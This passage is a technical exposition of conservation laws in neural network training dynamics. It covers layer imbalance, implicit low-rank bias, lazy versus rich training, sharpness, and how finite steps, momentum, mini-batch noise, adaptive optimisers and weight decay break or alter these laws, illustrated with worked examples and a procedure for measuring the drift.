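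With several outputs, even a time-warped mirror flow is generally unavailable. According to Marcotte and colleagues, a sufficient condition for a true mirror flow is that the gradients of the entries of W have zero Lie brackets with each other. Diagonal networks satisfy this condition. In a full two-layer network, the brackets produce rotations, as the count of conservation laws showed. W may then follow a closed equation even though no function Q predicts its end point.

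*On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) proves a partial result for wide networks whose second layer starts at zero and whose first layer satisfies W_1^T W_1 = cI. The singular values of W follow a mirror flow whose potential is the function Q above, with singular values in place of the w_i. The result does not describe the singular vectors, which can turn during training unless the inputs are whitened. As c shrinks, Q approaches a multiple of the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. A small nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices, just as a small ℓ1 norm favours sparse vectors.

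### Low rank and the dispute over norms

The question of whether small starts minimise the nuclear norm arose earlier, in matrix sensing, where a network has to recover an unknown matrix from a few linear measurements, such as some of its entries. Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in a special case, gradient flow on two factors started near zero finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and they conjectured that it always does.

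Arora and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They argued that training enlarges the large singular values at the expense of the small ones, that this effect is stronger in deeper networks, and that no simple norm captures it. In 2020, Razin and Cohen proved that in some matrix completion problems the rank falls during training while every norm grows without limit. They conjectured that training minimises rank rather than a norm.

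The matrix [[m, 1], [1, 0]], in which only m is unknown, shows how the two goals can conflict. Its singular values always multiply to 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(m² + 4). This is smallest at m = 0, where both singular values equal 1. At m = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one, although its nuclear norm is about five times as large.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2021), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, replaced the norm with a procedure. They study a symmetric matrix W = U U^T and a convex loss f(W). Their algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, builds up U one column at a time:

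1. Begin with W = 0.
2. Compute the top eigenvector of -∇f(W), the direction in which adding a rank-one matrix lowers the loss fastest.
3. Add a tiny multiple of that vector to U as a new column, and run gradient descent on all the columns until it stops.
4. Return to step 2 unless -∇f(W) has no positive eigenvalue, in which case W is a global minimum.

Li and colleagues give theoretical evidence that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialisation generically follows the same path, assuming among other things that the top eigenvalue is unique at every stage. This is the saddle-to-saddle picture, used here to predict the final matrix. They also used it to construct a problem in which the procedure does not end at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which refutes the 2017 conjecture. When the true matrix had low rank, the procedure generalised better in their experiments than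 an older greedy method that freezes the directions it has already chosen.

The procedure does not guarantee the lowest possible rank, because each stage starts from the result of the one before. "Rank minimisation" therefore describes only a tendency. Nuclear norm minimisation is still a correct prediction in the special cases where theorems support it.

Depth strengthens the tendency towards low-rank solutions at realistic starting sizes. Take modes of strengths 2 and 1 whose weights all start at 0.01. If the weights keep growing as they do early in training, then by the time the stronger mode's weights reach 1, the weaker mode's have reached 0.1 in a two-layer network but only about 0.02 in a three-layer one. The weaker mode's end-to-end strength is then 0.01 in the two-layer network and less than 0.00001 in the three-layer one. Li and colleagues prove for the early part of training that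 deeper factorisations follow the greedy path with a much weaker dependence on the starting size.

Balance also directly limits the rank of the hidden layer, because balanced layers have the same rank and the rank of W_2 cannot exceed the number of outputs. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this in *Position* to explain neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer of an image classifier comes to use only about as many directions as there are classes. Their derivation is informal and assumes that small initial weights keep the layers nearly balanced.

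### From starting weights to lazy or rich training

Training the diagonal network is lazy at c = 100 and rich at c = 0.01. Theorists measure the difference with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function of two inputs that gives how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for the other. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and training is lazy. If the kernel changes, the network is learning features, and training is rich.

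*An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, a talk by Kunin (2025), first gives the usual account that large starting weights make training lazy and small ones make it rich. The relative size of the layers also matters. For a two-layer linear network, Dominé and colleagues write the kernel in terms of the inputs and the two matrices W_2 W_2^T and W_1^T W_1. These matrices are the diagonal blocks of the matrix C in the Riccati solution, so that solution also predicts how the kernel changes.

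With a single hidden neuron and a single output, the kernel for inputs x and x' is b²(x·x') + (p·x)(p·x'). *Get rich quick* solves this model exactly for whitened inputs and finds three kinds of training:

- If b starts much larger than p, p does most of the learning while the constant b² dominates the kernel. Training is lazy. The paper calls this start upstream, because the earlier layer learns faster.
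- If the two are balanced, the kernel changes in both size and direction, so training is rich. From a small start, p first turns towards the target and then W grows.
- If p starts much larger than b, the start is downstream. The network quickly finds the best fit along the current direction of p, with little change in the kernel, and p turns only later. This is delayed rich training.

The delay can be long. With a target of length 1 and c = 100, the initial fit takes time of order 0.01, while the turning takes time of order 100. In the example with one data point, the turning never happens, because the error reaches zero at a perfect fit along the starting direction.

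For wider two-layer networks, the outcome of a strong imbalance also depends on the layer widths. The table gives the limits that *Get rich quick* derives when every hidden neuron has a large imbalance of the same sign and a starting direction that is not aligned with the target.

| Hidden layer | Second layer much larger | First layer much larger |
|---|---|---|
| At least as wide as both input and output | Lazy | Lazy |
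| Narrower than the input, at least as wide as the output | Lazy | Delayed rich |
| Narrower than the output, at least as wide as the input | Delayed rich | Lazy |

Training becomes rich at any of these widths as the imbalances of all the hidden neurons approach zero. Delayed rich training occurs when the larger layer lacks some of the directions the solution needs, so that layer eventually has to change. According to Nam and colleagues, balanced layers train nonlinearly even when their weights are large, so "small start" does not fully describe the rich regime.

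### What imbalance does to test error

*Get rich quick* concludes that upstream starts make linear networks lazy but can speed up feature learning in nonlinear ones. In a ReLU network, an upstream start with a small output lets the incoming weights change direction very fast. This changes which inputs activate each neuron, and it changes the kernel, although the weights move little.

Its main test trains a wide two-layer ReLU network, the student, on data from a narrow one, the teacher. Each student neuron starts with incoming weights of length τ/α and an outgoing weight of ±ατ. τ sets the overall scale, while α shifts weight magnitude between the layers without changing the starting function. The experiment used 100 inputs and measured test loss and kernel change over a grid of scales and imbalances. The lowest test loss came from small τ and an upstream imbalance. In a version with two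 inputs, the student's neurons lined up with the teacher's from an upstream start, but not from a downstream one at the same small scale.

Other experiments divided the first layer's starting weights by α. In networks without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's weights by α to keep the network's starting function the same. On artificial tasks with a hierarchical structure, changing α raised or lowered the number of examples the network needed. In image networks, it strengthened or weakened the tendency of first-layer filters to become edge detectors.

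The experiment on time to generalise used a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Reducing the initial variance of its embedding, which holds less than 6 per cent of the parameters, significantly shortened the time to grokking. The effect is clear in the plots, but a transformer has many layers and symmetries, so the result does not isolate any one conserved quantity.

Lazy training often generalises worse in practice. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who introduced the term in 2018, found that common convolutional networks for computer vision performed worse in this regime. However, lazy training is the better choice in the diagonal example if the true weights are (0.4, 0.8).

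### Are the invariants boring?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues in a post titled *PSA* that these conserved quantities "seem mostly boring". If a symmetry allows the weights to vary along some coordinate without changing the loss, the loss has no slope along that coordinate, so the coordinate keeps its starting value. The conserved quantity then only labels a position along a flat direction. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, it identifies which hyperbola the weights are on.

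Bushnaq contrasts this with physics, where energy and angular momentum are informative because systems with different values behave differently. A ball of gas with high values of both, for example, behaves very differently from one with low values. Two networks connected by a symmetry compute the same function, so an invariant that distinguishes them gives no information about what either network does. He grants that the invariants may help with bookkeeping in calculations about learning, but he doesn't see them giving conceptual insight into a model's internals. He also doubts that symmetries specific to one trained solution would yield anything better.

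One technical step in Bushnaq's argument is overstated, because rotations of the hidden layer leave the loss unchanged but have no corresponding conserved quantity. Correcting this would strengthen the argument, since it leaves fewer conserved quantities that could be of interest.

The objection holds for a network at a single moment, but not for a network in training. The diagonal starts with c = 0.01 and c = 100 are related by the kind of symmetry Bushnaq describes, since multiplying both a_i by 100 and dividing both b_i, which are zero, by 100 turns the first into the second. The two networks initially compute the same function and have the same loss. After training on the same data point, their outputs for the new input (1, 0) are 0.05 and 0.40 respectively. The rescaling preserves the function but changes how fast the individual weights move, so the two networks follow different paths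 to different solutions. c does therefore resemble the energy of the gas in that systems with different values of it go on to behave differently.

A commenter on the post describes the mechanism, which is that multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by α divides the gradient of that weight by α and multiplies the gradient of the outgoing weight by α. The commenter reports that choosing the scalings to minimise the total size of the gradient sped up training and made it possible to train networks of more than 100 layers without residual connections, which are shortcuts around layers. The commenter adds that normalisation layers seem to have much the same effect. The comment includes no data, so the student-teacher experiment is better evidence. It applied the rescaling symmetry to ReLU networks at the start of training, and the test losses differed.

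Bushnaq's objection still holds when the training data determine the function the network learns. In the two-weight network with target 2, initialisations with c = 3 and c = 0 both lead to a network that computes 2x, so knowing a trained network's value of c does not help predict its outputs.

The other case is when many functions fit the data but the invariant changes only the internal coordinates of the solution. Varre and colleagues prove that their wide networks, whose second layer starts at zero, learn the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm for every value of c. For the data point (1, 2) with target 2, the learned function is always (0.4, 0.8), and only the hidden layer differs. With c = 0.01, the singular values of W_1 end at about 0.95 and 0.1, so the layer is close to rank one and mostly represents the single combination of inputs needed for the task. With c = 100, both singular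 values are about 10 and the layer has hardly changed during training.

This second case makes no difference to the predictions, but it does affect whether the hidden layer has learned a feature. That matters to someone who studies the internal representations or plans to train the same layer on another task.

### Conserved quantities, sharpness and generalisation

*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022), by Zhao and colleagues, proposes a different link between conserved quantities and generalisation. Many researchers suspect that flat minima, where the loss curves gently, generalise better than sharp ones. If a conserved quantity determined the sharpness of the minimum, one could choose a good value for it before training.

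The two-weight network supports the step from invariant to sharpness. At a solution ab = s, the matrix of second derivatives has one zero eigenvalue, along the curve of solutions, and one equal to

a² + b² = √(c² + 4s²).

The balanced solution is therefore the flattest. With target 2, the sharpness is 4 for c = 0 and 5 for c = 3. For s = 1, Zhao and colleagues print twice the sharpness given here, but the diagonal entries of their matrix add up to √(c² + 4).

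They then trained two-layer networks with 50 hidden neurons and 750 weights, using whitened inputs and targets drawn from a normal distribution. Different starting variances for the two layers gave different values of Q, the difference between the layer energies. In the linear network, 700 of the 750 eigenvalues at the end of training were close to zero. The remaining 50, one for each entry of the 5-by-10 end-to-end matrix, tended to increase with Q. With ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, the eigenvalues also varied with Q, but in a more complicated way.

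These experiments did not measure test error. In the linear case, it could not have differed between global minima, because with whitened inputs they all have the same end-to-end matrix and so compute the same function, however sharp they are. Zhao and colleagues say only that Q may affect generalisation, and leave a systematic study to future work.

Where the function does vary, sharpness does not reliably predict how well it generalises. In the diagonal example, the sharpness at the solution is about 8 for c = 0.01, 17 for c = 3 and 500 for c = 100. The flattest of the three solutions has the lowest test error if the true weights are (0, 1) and the highest if they are (0.4, 0.8). The invariant affects both sharpness and generalisation here, so the two can be correlated across runs without one causing the other.

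In a second set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared training speeds at a fixed step size of 0.001. The number of steps to convergence correlated with Q in both linear and nonlinear networks. But changing the variances of the layers also changes their total size and the starting function, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of Q. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* makes a cleaner comparison between balanced and unbalanced starts with the same end-to-end matrix. At a fixed step size, the balanced start was the slowest of those tested, and convergence sped up as the imbalance grew.

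That result is evidence that imbalance causally affects speed at a given step size, but it doesn't justify unbalancing the layers. The same paper warns that imbalance may also change the largest usable step. In the two-weight network, imbalance lowers the largest stable step by the same factor that it raises the speed near the solution, because the error there decays at the rate a² + b², which is also the sharpness. Going from c = 0 to c = 3 raises the rate from 4 to 5 and lowers the largest stable step from 2/4 to 2/5. Imbalance therefore gives no speedup near the solution if the step size is always set to the same fraction of that limit.

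## Checking conservation in training with finite steps, momentum and mini-batches

In practice, training changes the weights in finite steps, often with momentum, and usually estimates the gradient from mini-batches of a few examples. Finite steps and momentum both change quantities that gradient flow conserves, and mini-batches add to the effect of the steps. In linear networks, one can calculate the size of these changes.

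### What one step does to the imbalance

In the two-weight network, let r = 2 - ab be the current error. One step of gradient descent with step size h (the η of the opening section) replaces a by a + hrb and b by b + hra. The new imbalance is

(a + hrb)² - (b + hra)² = (1 - h²r²)(a² - b²).

The term 2hrab appears in both squares and cancels, which is why c = a² - b² stays constant under gradient flow. The terms in h² do not cancel, so each step multiplies c by 1 - h²r². *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) builds a theory of large-step training on this identity.

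At the starting point (√3, 0), r = 2, so a step of size 0.1 reduces c from 3 to 2.88. A step ten times smaller changes c by a hundredth as much, but training then takes about ten times as many steps, so the drift is second order in h for one step and first order for a whole run. For small h, the logarithm of c falls by h times the integral of r² over training. From this starting point, the integral is log 3 - ½, or about 0.60.

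| Step size h | Drift in the first step | Final c | Total drift | Total drift divided by h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.782 | 0.218 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.902 | 0.098 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0012 | 2.982 | 0.018 | 1.8 |

With h = 0.1 the weights end near (1.96, 1.02) instead of (2, 1). The network still computes 2x, but its weights are slightly more balanced.

### Matrices can drift out of balance

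For full weight matrices, write G_l for the right-hand side of the training equation for layer l. One step adds h G_l to W_l. The terms in h cancel as before, and the imbalance changes by exactly

h² (G_l G_l^T - G_(l+1)^T G_(l+1)).

Taking the trace shows that the difference between two layer energies drifts by h² times the difference between the layers' squared gradient norms. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) proves that this version also holds for ReLU networks without biases.

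Small steps can create an imbalance between matrix layers, whereas with single weights they can only shrink an existing one. For example, if both layers start as the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with whitened inputs and the target [[1, 1], [0, 1]], then D_1 = 0, and G_1 and G_2 both equal R = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. After one step with h = 0.1, D_1 is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and -0.01. The two layer energies are still equal, so logging only their difference would miss the drift.

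Because of this growth, convergence proofs cannot use the imbalance as a quantity that never rises. For two layers, Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, corrects the size of the imbalance by adding a smoothed and capped version of the loss and a penalty that applies when both layers are large. For suitable constants, the corrected quantity falls at every step by at least a quarter of h² times the squared gradient. The weights therefore stay bounded and the loss converges from every start, for any step size below a threshold that depends only on the loss function, although the loss may rise along the way.

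Gan's theorem requires a convex loss whose gradient with respect to W is bounded, such as cross-entropy when it has a finite minimum. It does not cover the squared loss, whose gradient is unbounded. In the two-weight network with h = 0.1, every start with a = b above 4.69 diverges. The weights need not converge even when the loss does. Gan constructs a smooth, strictly convex loss for which the weights spiral forever.

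### When the step is too large for the solution

Near a solution, one step multiplies the error by about 1 - h(a² + b²), so the error shrinks only if the sharpness a² + b² = √(c² + 4s²) is below 2/h.

With h = 0.45, the stability limit on sharpness, 2/h, is 4.44. The solution (2, 1), where gradient flow from (√3, 0) ends, has a sharpness of 5, so it is unstable. The balanced solution is stable because its sharpness is only 4. Gradient descent from (√3, 0) never gets close to (2, 1). Its first step cuts c from 3 to 0.57 and raises ab from 0 to 2.7, overshooting the target. The error then alternates in sign as it shrinks, and the weights converge to about (1.49, 1.34), where c is 0.44 and the sharpness is 4.02.

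Even larger steps, with h|r| above 1, reverse the sign of c. They shrink its magnitude if h|r| is below √2 and increase it if h|r| is above √2. From the same start, a step of 0.8 would change c from 3 to -4.68.

Training can also move away from an unstable solution that it has almost reached. A run that starts at (2, 1.01), again with h = 0.45, has an initial error of only 0.02. The error changes sign at every step and grows to 0.62 after 19 steps. Each step also multiplies c by 1 - h²r², which eventually lowers the sharpness enough for the oscillation to die out. The run ends with c at about 1.44 and a sharpness of 4.25, below the limit of 4.44.

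Hofmann calls such an episode a burst and derives an approximate formula for its end point by averaging over the oscillation. For this example, the formula predicts a final sharpness of 4.27. The averaged equations also explain why the run ends below the limit. When the sharpness falls to the limit, the error is already shrinking but not yet zero, so c keeps falling until the oscillation dies out.

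Above h = 0.5, even the balanced solution is unstable. For h = 0.55, the product ab ends up alternating between about 1.33 and 2.49, and near this cycle the imbalance shrinks by a fifth every two steps. Hofmann shows that a balanced network keeps a stable cycle of length two up to h = 0.618. As h increases further, cycles of length four, eight and so on appear, followed by chaos, but the motion can remain bounded up to h = 1.

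### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch training of neural networks often drives the sharpness up to about 2/h. The sharpness then stays near that value while the loss continues to fall overall, despite frequent short rises. They called this regime the edge of stability. The two-weight network reproduces the sharpness's return from above 2/h, but as Hofmann points out, it does not explain the slow rise towards 2/h.

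Depth determines how easily a linear network reaches this regime. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, study networks with one output and prove a lower limit on the sharpness of any solution. With whitened inputs, the loss used here and target weights of length s, the smallest possible sharpness is the value already given for balanced layers,

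N s^(2-2/N).

For s = 2, this is 4 with two layers, 7.6 with three and 34.8 with ten. The corresponding largest usable step sizes are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.057. In Marion and Chizat's experiments, training failed above the predicted step size, and the initial size of the weights hardly affected the step size at which it began to fail.

They also prove that gradient flow from small starting weights ends at a solution whose sharpness is at most a constant times this minimum. The constant depends on how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions, but not on width or depth. The bound holds because small starting weights have small imbalances, which gradient flow conserves, so the layers end with nearly equal norms. In their experiments, larger random starting weights led to sharper solutions until the sharpness levelled off at 2/h, a limit set by the step size h.

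Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, study how the imbalance changes in deeper networks when the step h is too large even for the flattest solution. They assume that the layers' singular vectors are already aligned with the target, so each mode behaves like a network with one weight per layer. One layer starts at zero and the others at a small multiple α of the identity. For a mode of strength s, let S = N s^(2-2/N). They prove that if h lies between 2/S and 2√2/S and α is small enough, the gap between the layers' squared singular values never grows, and strictly shrinks whenever the mode is below its target. Since the oscillation keeps returning below the target, they conclude that the gap decays to zero.

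One test of this used a three-layer network with 50-by-50 weight matrices and a target with strengths 10, 9.5 and 9. By the formula, these modes lose stability at step sizes of about 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036. As the step size passed these values, the number of modes with lasting oscillations rose from one to three. Above the largest value, the gap fell steadily to zero. In a separate two-weight example with a target of 5, gradient flow kept the gap constant, a step size just below the limit reduced it until the oscillation stopped, and a larger step size removed it altogether.

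The alignment assumption fails more easily when modes have similar strengths. For two layers and two modes, with the stronger mode oscillating in a cycle of length two, Hofmann proves that alignment is stable only if h(s_1 + s_2) < 2. With strengths 2 and 1, the stronger mode starts oscillating at h = 0.5, but alignment would fail only above h = 0.67. With strengths 2 and 1.8, alignment would fail above h = 0.53. In simulations of this second case, once alignment failed, the modes kept rotating into each other and the loss did not reach zero.

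### Averaging out the oscillation

Central flow describes training at the edge of stability by replacing the oscillating weights with a smooth average path. This path follows gradient flow plus a correction that depends on the size and direction of the oscillations. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, calculate how this correction affects the conserved quantities.

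In the two-weight network it always moves c towards zero while the oscillation lasts. Any stable end point must satisfy

|c| ≤ 2√(1/h² - s²),

which is the condition that the sharpness is at most 2/h. In three runs with target 1 and step sizes between 0.90 and 0.96, the final imbalance lay on this bound. Central flow holds the sharpness at 2/h once it gets there, so it has no reason to go further. Gradient descent can. For s = 2 and h = 0.45 the bound is 1.94, but the burst from (2, 1.01) continued to 1.44.

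For matrices, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis used a network with two hidden neurons, three inputs and three outputs, which has three conserved quantities. With one oscillating direction, only one combination of the three drifts at any moment. But that combination changes during training, and no fixed combination was conserved over the whole run.

They also tested a ReLU network with three hidden neurons. The imbalances of individual neurons drifted in both directions, and the measured rates matched the formula as long as no ReLU unit switched on or off during an oscillation. In longer runs, a unit did so within ten steps. Therefore, although large steps push towards balance in the scalar case, they do not do so for every layer or neuron.

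### How the total drift scales

Medeiros measured the drift over whole training runs, mostly using two-layer ReLU networks trained on 200 artificial data points from five classes. With very small steps, the difference in layer energies changed by less than 0.003 per cent. With larger steps, the total drift grew roughly as h^1.16, where h is the step size. A linear network gave an exponent of 1.10, close to the 1.08 of a comparable ReLU network, so the activation function does not cause the exponent to differ from 1.

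The two-weight example has almost the same exponent. Between h = 0.01 and h = 0.1, the total drift in the table rises by a factor of 11.9, or about h^1.08. The drift is still first order in h, and the exponent is slightly above 1 because of a correction that grows as the step size approaches the stability limit.

In runs with a fixed number of steps, the way the drift scales with h also depends on how much each mode has learned. If the steps are so small that a mode hardly learns, each step adds about the same amount of drift, so the total is proportional to h². Once the mode has converged, the total is proportional to h. A network with both kinds of modes has an exponent between 1 and 2. Medeiros derives a formula from this idea by assuming that the error in each mode decays at a constant rate, which is accurate near a solution but not during a plateau. The formula predicted the drift in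 ReLU networks to within 14 to 27 per cent.

The exponent also rose with depth, from 1.07 for two layers to 1.72 for eight. With squared loss it exceeded 1.6 in wide networks, but with cross-entropy it stayed near 1. Medeiros reports a 5,500-fold increase in drift at the edge of stability. Part of that increase comes from using larger steps. These networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor, so the exponents may not carry over to large models.

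### Momentum replaces stretches by rotations

Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights by a fading sum of past gradients. In continuous time this gives the weights inertia:

d²a/dt² + τ da/dt = b r,  d²b/dt² + τ db/dt = a r,

where τ is a friction constant. Differentiating c = a² - b² twice and inserting these equations gives

d²c/dt² + τ dc/dt = 2[(da/dt)² - (db/dt)²].

The force terms cancel, but the squared-velocity terms remain. Starting from rest at (√3, 0), b accelerates first and c begins to fall, so c is not conserved here even with infinitely small steps.

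Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, worked out which conservation laws remain with momentum, allowing the laws to depend on time and velocity as well as the weights. For a two-layer linear network with r hidden neurons, where r is not too large, the number of laws drops from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r - 1)/2. For a two-layer ReLU network, it drops from r to zero. The two-weight network also loses its only law.

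The surviving laws come from rotations of the hidden layer, the same symmetries that produce no law under gradient flow. With one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the conserved quantity is

e^(τt) × (a_1 a_2' - a_2 a_1' + b_1 b_2' - b_2 b_1'),

where a prime marks a rate of change. Apart from the factor for friction, this is an angular momentum. A rotation leaves kinetic energy unchanged because it does not alter the lengths of velocities, whereas a stretch does. Tanaka and Kunin (2021), in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, call the latter "kinetic symmetry breaking". If training starts from rest, the angular momentum is zero and stays zero, so the law imposes a restriction but carries no information about the starting weights.

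The usual momentum parameter β complicates the picture. If β stays fixed while the step shrinks, the inertia disappears as well. Tanaka and Kunin approximate the discrete updates by

(h/2)(1 + β) × acceleration + (1 - β) × velocity = -(slope of the loss).

At β = 0, this equation describes plain gradient descent, whose finite steps act like a small mass. Inserting it into the calculation for c recovers the drift rate -h r² c. For small steps and β above zero, the total drift is (1 + β)/(1 - β) times that of plain gradient descent with the same effective step size h/(1 - β), which is a factor of 19 at β = 0.9. The imbalance law therefore still holds in the limit of small h, but momentum makes the approach to that limit much slower.

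### Mini-batch noise

The gradient noise from random batches cannot make c move up and down at random, because each batch's loss depends on the weights only through W, so the terms in h cancel for every batch separately. If the two-weight network always has the input 1, each step multiplies c by 1 - h²r², where r is now the mean error on that batch.

The noise nevertheless adds to the drift, because the average of r² includes the variance of r. Suppose the labels are randomly 1 or 3, with a mean of 2. At ab = 2 the mean error is zero, so full-batch training stops and c stays constant. With batches of one example, the error is 1 or -1. A step of 0.1 then multiplies c by 0.99, so c halves in about 70 steps, or somewhat sooner because ab also fluctuates. Hofmann likewise finds that, below the stability limit, persistent label noise draws the network towards balance. But if the network can fit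 every example exactly, all the batch errors vanish at the solution and the drift stops.

In larger networks, the matrix formula for the drift holds for each batch when it is evaluated with that batch's gradients, and the noise can increase or decrease individual imbalances. The cancellation also depends on the source of the noise, because random numbers added directly to the weights, as in Langevin training, do not respect the symmetry.

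### Adaptive optimisers and normalisation

The Adam optimiser divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In a simplified version, every weight moves at the same speed, and the gradient determines only its direction. For positive a, b and r, both weights grow equally fast, so a - b is conserved instead of c = a² - b². From (1.1, 0.1), training ends at (2, 1) and c rises from 1.2 to 3, no matter how small the steps are.

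This drift comes from the optimiser, not the step size. In Medeiros's runs with Adam, the drift grew only as h^0.56, so reducing the step removed it much more slowly than in gradient descent. We would expect this if part of the drift remains in the small-step limit, but the real Adam also averages past gradients, and the exponent alone is not enough to tell the causes apart.

Some other optimisers have their own exact conservation laws. Marcotte and colleagues consider a mirror flow that keeps weights positive by multiplying each weight's gradient by the weight. In the two-weight network, both weights then change at the rate abr, so a - b is conserved here too. For two-layer linear networks, they find as many laws as hidden neurons under this flow, and none when momentum is added.

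Gradient flow keeps the norm of a weight vector w constant if a normalisation layer follows it, because the gradient g is perpendicular to w. But a finite step makes w longer, since by Pythagoras |w|² grows by h²|g|². The longer w becomes, the less a step of a given size turns it. Past gradients thus reduce the effective step size, much as in RMSProp, an optimiser that divides its steps by a running average of gradient sizes. Tanaka and Kunin make this analogy exact for their continuous equation.

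### The VGG-16 test and what followed

*Neural Mechanics* showed in 2020 that one can follow these drifts in a full-sized network. Its test used VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLU units, trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256. For a pair of adjacent convolutional layers, the paper tracked the difference between the squared norms of the weights into and out of each channel, the convolutional counterpart of a neuron. Without weight decay, its formula says that this difference changes at the rate

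h × (squared gradient of the incoming weights - squared gradient of the outgoing weights).

The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly, while individual weights moved erratically. The formula uses squared gradients recorded during the same run, so the match confirms that the formula accounts for the drift, but not that it can forecast the drift before training. The column sums of the last weight matrix don't require these recorded gradients when the loss is cross-entropy, because gradient steps leave the sums unchanged and their path depends only on weight decay and momentum.

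*Neural Mechanics* treats finite steps as a small correction to gradient flow. Marcotte and colleagues later asked which conservation laws remain when momentum changes the gradient flow equation. Ghosh and colleagues, Hofmann, and Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, also in later work, studied steps so large that training oscillates. The later theory is more precise about large steps, but it was tested on much smaller networks than the VGG-16 used in *Neural Mechanics*.

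### A measuring procedure

The following procedure checks a conservation law in a training run. It starts with plain gradient descent because any other optimiser changes the prediction.

1. **Log the right quantity.** In a linear network, record every full matrix D_l and not only its trace. In a ReLU network, record each neuron's squared incoming weights minus its squared outgoing weights, and count the neuron's bias among the incoming weights. Also record the loss and each layer's gradient, and measure the sharpness from time to time. Use double precision, since rounding errors can hide a small drift.
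2. **Check single steps.** Compute h²(G_l G_l^T - G_(l+1)^T G_(l+1)) from the gradients that the step used, including the same mini-batch, and compare it with the actual change in D_l. For a ReLU network compare only the diagonal entries. If the two agree up to rounding error, the law is right and the finite step accounts for all of the drift.
3. **Scale the drift.** Divide the change in D_l by the combined energy of the two layers. Dividing by the starting value of D_l fails for balanced networks, where it is zero.
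4. **Halve the step.** Repeat the run from the same weights with half the step size and twice as many steps. The total drift should roughly halve, and the drift of the very first step should fall to a quarter. If the total drift levels off at a nonzero value instead, the quantity is not conserved for this model and optimiser.
5. **Compare the sharpness with 2/h.** Near or above this limit, halving the step can take the run out of the oscillating regime, and the drift may fall by far more than half. To see the slow trend in such a run, follow Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis and average the weights of two consecutive steps before computing the imbalance.
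6. **Change the data.** Repeat the test on other datasets, because some quantities stay constant only for a particular one.

Adding a bias is a good test of step 4. Medeiros found that biases break the conservation of the difference in layer energies. In the network b(ax + d), where d is the hidden neuron's bias, gradient flow on one training example changes a² - b² at the rate -2bdr, so smaller steps do not remove the drift. Gradient flow does conserve a² + d² - b², so the drift in this quantity disappears as the step size goes to zero.

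## Adding weight decay and noise

Weight decay breaks the conservation laws too, but at a rate that one can calculate before training. With strength g, it adds g/2 times the sum of all the layer energies to the loss, which adds -g W_l to the velocity of layer l. Without it, W_l W_l^T and W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1) change at the same rate. With it, each also shrinks at 2g times its own size, so their difference obeys

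dD_l/dt = -2g D_l,  and therefore D_l(t) = e^(-2gt) D_l(0).

The new conserved quantity is e^(2gt) D_l. It stays constant for any data and any loss that depends only on W, if both layers have the same g.

In the two-weight network with target 2, start (√3, 0) and g = 0.1, the imbalance c falls from 3 to 1.10 at t = 5 and 0.41 at t = 10. The product ab approaches the target much sooner, reaching about 1.87 at t = 1. Both weights eventually converge to √1.9, so ab ends at 1.9 instead of 2.

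### The cheapest factorisation of a matrix

Inserting G = I + εA and its inverse after layer l keeps W fixed and changes the sum of the layer energies by 2ε⟨A, D_l⟩, to first order in ε. If D_l is not zero, some choice of A lowers the sum. For a given W, the sum can therefore be smallest only where every imbalance D_l is zero.

Lindsey and Menon prove the converse for square layers and a W of full rank: every balanced factorisation of W has the smallest possible sum. Their proof uses the Kempf-Ness theorem from geometric invariant theory, which studies how groups of transformations act on spaces. The scalar case shows the idea. Replacing (a, b) by (e^θ a, e^(-θ) b) keeps ab fixed and gives the total energy

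a² e^(2θ) + b² e^(-2θ),

which is a convex function of θ, so its only stationary point is its minimum. The rank condition matters because at (√3, 0), where ab = 0, rescaling can lower the energy forever without reaching a minimum.

The singular values of balanced layers are the N-th roots of W's singular values σ_i, so the smallest sum of layer energies is N times the sum of the σ_i^(2/N). For two layers this is twice the nuclear norm of W, so weight decay on the layers is equivalent to penalizing W by g times its nuclear norm. With whitened inputs, this penalty lowers the strength of each learned mode from s to s - g, and the network does not learn modes weaker than g.

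In deeper networks, weight decay can eliminate strong modes as well. With three equal weights and target 2, each weight a follows da/dt = 2a² - ga early in training. For g = 0.1, weights that start below about 0.05 decay to zero, although without weight decay their product would eventually reach the target.

Weight decay also gradually removes the starting imbalance's effect on the learned function. In the diagonal network trained on the single point x = (1, 2), y = 2, a start with c = 100 led to the weights (0.40, 0.80) without weight decay. With g = 0.01, the network still fits the point near those weights at first, by about t = 0.02. As c decays, the weight on the smaller input falls to about 0.2 at t = 300 and 0.03 at t = 500. The final weights are (0, 0.9975) for any positive starting c. The starting imbalance still matters if training stops within the first few hundred time units.

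### A balancing flow and a learning flow

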